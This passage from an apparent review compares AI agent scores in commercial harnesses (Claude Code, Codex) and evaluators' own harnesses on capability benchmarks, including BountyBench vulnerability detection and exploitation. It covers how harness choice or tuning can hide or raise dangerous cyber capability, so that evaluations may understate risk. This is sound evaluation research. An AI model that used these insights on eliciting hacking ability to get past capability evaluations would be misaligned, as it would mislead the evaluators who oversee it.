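METR compared each product with whichever of its own two harnesses did better with the same model in preliminary measurements, which was ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. This made the comparison harder for the products, but it suits an evaluator who reports the best result from any harness. It doesn't show whether Codex is any worse than a plain loop, because Triframe makes many model calls for each action and its lead could come from those extra calls.

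METR also looked for faults in its port by reading transcripts from tasks on which a product did much worse than METR's own harness. In some cases the scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored those runs. Because METR checked only tasks where the product was behind, the check could hardly have lowered the products' scores, and the products still did not outperform METR's harness. But the check could have missed a fault that slightly lowered a product's scores on many tasks, or one that made both harnesses fail.

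The transcripts contained some characteristic mistakes. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, noticed only at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR suspects that the model tends to tick items off a list and not reopen them. Claude Code's prompt asks for to-do lists, so the harness may have encouraged this. In another task, which limited the number of queries to a function, Opus 4.5 repeatedly used up most of its queries in a script that didn't print the results. That could happen in any harness with a shell. GPT-5 offered help to an absent user, and METR thinks the lack of dialogue may have put the model in a situation unlike its training.

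METR calls its versions of the products "still rough around the edges" and expects that small changes, such as telling the agent not to give up early, could improve them moderately. Quadrupling the token budget barely changed Claude Code's result, so a shortage of tokens probably didn't limit it. A bigger limitation of the comparison is that METR ran Codex with GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which might use the product much better. METR doubts that switching models would more than double the time horizon.

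### A model named after the product

In November 2025, METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex and estimated a 50% time horizon of less than an hour, according to its report on the model. In METR's own harness, the horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. A simple harness with automatic compaction also appeared to do worse than METR's.

If METR had used only Codex, the new model would have looked weaker than GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. So testing a model only in the product can also make it look safer than it is.

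The size of this gap is uncertain. METR could not run Codex on exactly the same tasks for technical reasons, though it considered the two sets reasonably comparable. It suspects that OpenAI designed Codex around somewhat different ways of working. The port may also have been faulty, since the later trial with GPT-5, which used a new task suite and a newer version of Codex, found no significant difference.

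METR estimated that, in the worst case, OpenAI's models would reach a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It argued that the risks it was studying would stay low up to about 20 hours, so a harness that doubled the horizon would take the worst case past that level, to almost 27 hours. METR thought a change of harness was unlikely to alter its conclusions. OpenAI had told it that any techniques known to improve performance drastically had been shared, but METR did not verify this independently.

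METR had also tried Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025 and later with Claude Opus 4, and saw no major improvement. In its trials with five models, neither product has clearly beaten METR's own harnesses.

### BountyBench

METR's time horizon combines cybersecurity tasks with software engineering and AI research tasks, so BountyBench is a more direct test of hacking. Zhang and colleagues built three tasks around each of 40 known flaws. In Detect, the agent must find a flaw without any hint. In Exploit, it receives a report on the flaw and must write a working attack. In Patch, it must fix the flaw without breaking the software.

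The table shows how many of the 40 tasks each agent solved within three attempts.

| Model and harness | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 in Codex CLI | 5 (12.5%) | 19 (47.5%) | 36 (90%) |
| o3 in the researchers' harness | 0 | 15 (37.5%) | 14 (35%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Claude Code | 2 (5%) | 23 (57.5%) | 35 (87.5%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the researchers' harness | 2 (5%) | 27 (67.5%) | 24 (60%) |

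Codex's lead in patching is far too large to be explained by chance. Claude Code's lead narrowly misses the strict standard that Zhang and colleagues used, which requires that the two 95 percent intervals not overlap. None of the differences in Exploit are significant, and they point in opposite directions for the two models.

The limits were very unequal, though. Zhang and colleagues stopped their own harness after 50 model calls and allowed it 8,192 tokens of input and 8,192 of output. They set no limit on calls or tokens for the products. Liu and Han later found that Claude Code's preamble alone was about twice as long as the harness's input limit. An agent repairing a large program under that limit cannot keep most of what it has read in context.

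Another result suggests that the researchers' harness limited o3 in particular. GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before answering, exploited 22 flaws and patched 20 in the same harness, more than o3 on both tasks. The output limit may have cut off o3's reasoning. o3's patching runs cost $298 in the researchers' harness and an estimated $45 in Codex, so low spending was not the reason.

Zhang and colleagues give more credit to the products' tools. Codex has `apply_patch`, which checks an edit before making it and returns a clear error if something is wrong, while agents in the researchers' harness had to edit files with shell commands. In one task, GPT-4.1 spent many steps trying to apply its own changes. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model, Claude Code's patches blocked the attack for all 40 flaws and kept the software working for 35, while patches made in the researchers' harness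 blocked 34 attacks and kept the software working in 24 cases.

Good editing tools probably helped these 2025 models, but the tools may matter less now, since a newer Claude model did about as well without them in Liu and Han's test.

The products' tools gave no consistent advantage in writing attacks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that coding tools don't necessarily help with this task and may add needless complexity. They attribute Claude's strong result in their own harness to its thinking mode. In 20 of its 27 successful attacks, the model tested its script before submitting it. They gave Claude a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens in their harness, but their command for Claude Code doesn't set one, so the two runs may have differed in more than the harness. With o3, Codex succeeded at more attacks than the researchers' harness, although it refused far more often.

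The Detect results matter most for an inability claim. An evaluator who had used only the researchers' harness would have reported that o3 found none of the 40 flaws unaided, yet a customer using Codex could have found five. The difference could be due to chance (exact McNemar test, p = 0.063) or to the unequal limits. Still, anyone claiming inability has to rule out the possibility that a product agent can succeed where the evaluator's harness recorded only failures.

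Web access probably played little part in these results, because Claude Code did not use its page-fetching tool in any of the tasks in the table. It fetched live pages three times, all in a version of Detect that gave the agent hints, and one fetch returned the official description of the flaw.

### A cyber benchmark that changed the models too

In the newer *CRSBench Results*, published by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), five product agents had to find and then fix 51 vulnerabilities. OpenSSF says it used identical prompts and changed only the harness, but its table lists a different model for every agent.

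| Harness and model | Found and fixed, of 51 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 42 |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.1 | 35 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Flash | 29 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 28 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16 |

The best and worst results both come from Claude Code, so changing only the model produced the full spread. This table doesn't show whether Codex is a better or worse harness than OpenCode.

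In a separate test of bug fixing, OpenSSF again ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, but it ran Codex with GPT-5.4 and Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro, both stronger models than before. All three products had success rates between 86.3 and 87.3 percent. This doesn't prove that the harnesses are equal either, since a stronger model could make up for a weaker harness.

### Research and biology tasks

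Claude Code and Codex both scored lower than a smaller harness in *TxBench-PP* (Le, Ramasamy and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents 100 tasks from early drug discovery, such as deciding from laboratory measurements which compounds really bind to a protein. The tasks are not dangerous, but they require an agent to draw conclusions from biological data, as some tests of biological capability might.

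Each model ran three times per task in its developer's product and in Pi, a harness with a simple loop and three tools. Pi led Claude Code by an average of 4.4 percentage points over three Claude Opus models, with a 95 percent interval of 1.2 to 7.8. It led Codex by 5.5 points over two GPT models, with an interval of 1.2 to 9.8. Pi was ahead with all five models. For comparison, replacing Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7 in Pi raised the score by 4.6 points.

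Le and colleagues suggest several causes, none of which accounts for the whole gap. Runs failed for technical reasons 1.8 percent of the time in Claude Code and 0.6 percent in Pi, so these failures explain at most 1.2 points of the gap. Codex never showed the model the figures in the data, which must have hurt its results on tasks that depended on them. But Pi's advantage was about the same on tasks with and without images, and Claude Code showed the model the figures more reliably than Pi did. Pi also reached answers in fewer steps, perhaps because its shorter instructions left the model freer to concentrate on the data, though nobody has tested that explanation.

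The harness made less difference on AI research and engineering tasks. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 36 tasks in which an agent has 2 to 12 hours to improve something that already works, such as a training method or graphics-processor code. Scores run from 0 to 1 and depend on how the result compares with the starting version and an expert's solution. The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7-Code in Claude Code, in each company's own product and in OpenCode, three times per task.

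Each model's average best-of-three score differed by at most 0.035 between harnesses. Averages over all runs varied somewhat more. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.019 higher in Codex than in Claude Code, and Kimi averaged 0.055 higher in its own product than in Claude Code. OpenCode produced almost the same gains over Claude Code, 0.014 for GPT-5.5 and 0.046 for Kimi. Both models did slightly better outside Claude Code, but the products made for them had almost no advantage over OpenCode, an open-source harness made for any model.

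Li and colleagues got a larger gain by adapting a harness to the tasks. They had Claude Opus 4.8 study another model's runs in Claude Code on three tasks and revise the harness's instructions over four rounds. Under the revised instructions, the agent was to work out what the scoring rewards, save its best version and try a larger change when progress stalls. The last instruction addresses the kind of mistake METR saw when Opus 4.5 stuck to its four-step plan.

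The average score rose by 0.12 on the three tasks used for tuning and by 0.06 on other tasks of the same type. With GPT-5.5, the same harness gained 0.03 on that type of task. There was no clear gain on other types. The 0.12 gain overstates the method's benefit because the optimizer had seen those tasks, but the 0.06 gain is still larger than any Li and colleagues measured from moving Kimi or GPT-5.5 out of Claude Code. An attacker who spent some time adapting a harness to one kind of attack might therefore gain more than one who only switched products.

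*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tested an Inspect-based ReAct agent and two commercial products, but with different models. The agents had to improve on existing methods from five machine-learning papers, with the papers' own new methods removed. The table gives the average score as a share of the papers' published results.

| Harness | Model | Standard limits | Average score |
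|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct agent built on Inspect | GPT-5 | $10 and 12 hours | 0.39 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | $20 and 24 hours | 0.24 |
| Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex | $20 and 24 hours | 0.62 |

Codex may have led because of its newer model. The larger budget probably mattered less, since the ReAct agent gained nothing when Garikaparthi and colleagues gave its best runs another $10 and 12 hours. Claude Code's low average comes mostly from three tasks on which it produced no valid result and scored zero. On a fourth task, it scored 0.985, the highest of any agent. Repeated runs of the ReAct agent on that task averaged 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.39, so five tasks are far too few to rank these systems.

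### Open-source harnesses on terminal tasks

Vats and Golev tested three open-source harnesses and found that pass rates with the same model differed by no more than 8 percentage points. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose passed 48 percent, and OpenCode and OpenHands each passed 50 percent. With MiniMax M2.5, Goose passed 38 percent and the other two each passed 46 percent. The 95 percent interval for that 8-point gap runs from zero to 18 points, so OpenCode and OpenHands may have a real advantage over Goose with this model.

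The harnesses failed in different ways. Goose often stopped without a solution, while OpenHands was the only one to submit wrong solutions that looked finished. On the eight tasks that required writing a program from scratch, OpenHands passed 11 of 16 attempts, while the others passed 6 each. Vats and Golev compared many categories, so a lead of that size in one of them could be due to chance. They warn against applying their results to closed commercial products.

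### The same-model results side by side

The table leaves out ResearchGym and CRSBench because their comparisons changed both the model and the harness. A positive number means the first harness named did better.

| Source and model | Harnesses | Tasks | Network access | Result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code, ReAct | Time-horizon suite | Not stated | No clear difference | First ahead in 50.7% of samples |
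| METR, GPT-5 | Codex, Triframe | Time-horizon suite | Not stated | Leans towards Triframe | First ahead in 14.5% of samples |
| METR, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Codex, METR's own | Similar but not identical sets | Not stated | Under 1 hour, against 2 h 42 min | METR's own: 75 to 350 min |
| Zhang and colleagues, o3 | Codex CLI, researchers' own | 40 attacks | Open | +10 points | Not significant |
| Zhang and colleagues, o3 | Codex CLI, researchers' own | 40 repairs | Open | +55 points | Significant, but unequal limits |
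| Zhang and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Code, researchers' own | 40 attacks | Open | −10 points | Not significant |
| Zhang and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Code, researchers' own | 40 repairs | Open | +27.5 points | Intervals just overlap; unequal limits |
| Le and colleagues, three Claude Opus models | Claude Code, Pi | 100 drug-discovery tasks | Not stated | −4.4 points | −7.8 to −1.2 |
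| Le and colleagues, two GPT models | Codex, Pi | 100 drug-discovery tasks | Not stated | −5.5 points | −9.8 to −1.2 |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | Codex, OpenCode | 36 research and engineering tasks | Same for both | +0.005 on a scale of 0 to 1 | Three runs per task |
| Vats and Golev, MiniMax M2.5 | OpenCode, Goose | 50 terminal tasks | Same for both | +8 points | 0 to +18 |

### Why the results differ

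Unequal limits probably explain much of the contrast between BountyBench and the other comparisons. Where the limits were similar, no company's own product scored more than a few points higher overall than a general-purpose harness. The same is true of the Claude model in Liu and Han's comparison of three harnesses and of Arjmandi's results with Claude and GPT models.

The results also depend on the quality of the harness the product is compared with. METR had revised its main harness many times before it tried Codex, so it was comparing the product with software it had developed for long unattended tasks. BountyBench's harness was a simple loop with a very short memory. An evaluator whose harness resembles BountyBench's can't rely on METR's finding that products add little.

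Some comparisons also remove part of what distinguishes a harness. Vats and Golev gave all three harnesses nearly the same system prompt and working instructions, so they mostly compared the tools and how each harness handled the conversation. METR kept the products' elaborate prompts, and only a comparison that does this could detect an advantage that comes from a product's prompt.

File-editing tools help an agent repair software, which fits the products' large leads in Patch. They help much less with reading laboratory data or writing a short attack script, and on those tasks the products led by less or fell behind. A result on bug fixes is therefore weak evidence about hacking or biology, even for the same model and product version.

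Studies can also disagree because they count repeated attempts differently. Li and colleagues found that the choice of harness affected a model's average more than its best result, and Le and colleagues' results fit that pattern. On average across their five models, Pi solved 66 of the 100 tasks at least once in three runs and the products solved 64, but Pi solved 37 tasks in all three runs and the products only 29. The harness had little effect on which tasks a model could solve and more on how reliably it solved them.

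An attacker who can retry without consequence would therefore lose little by choosing the less reliable harness, while one whose first failure would alert the target would lose more. A test that counts a success in any of several attempts, as BountyBench does, better reflects the situation of the attacker who can retry.

Little of this evidence comes from offline tests. Liu and Han cut off web access for their comparison, but BountyBench's agents had access, and ResearchGym's could search the web with 160 addresses blocked. METR scanned its runs for cheating and reviewed the suspicious ones by hand, which reduces the risk that copied answers affected its result but does not show how much worse a product performs without its search tool.

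The evidence on hacking is also old. BountyBench used models from early 2025 and a Codex version from the product's first weeks. Repeating its Detect tasks with a current model and the same generous limits for both harnesses would be a much better test of whether a product agent can find flaws that an evaluator's harness misses. The evaluator would need new flaws, because most of the original 40 became public in 2024 or 2025 and a current model may have read about them in training.
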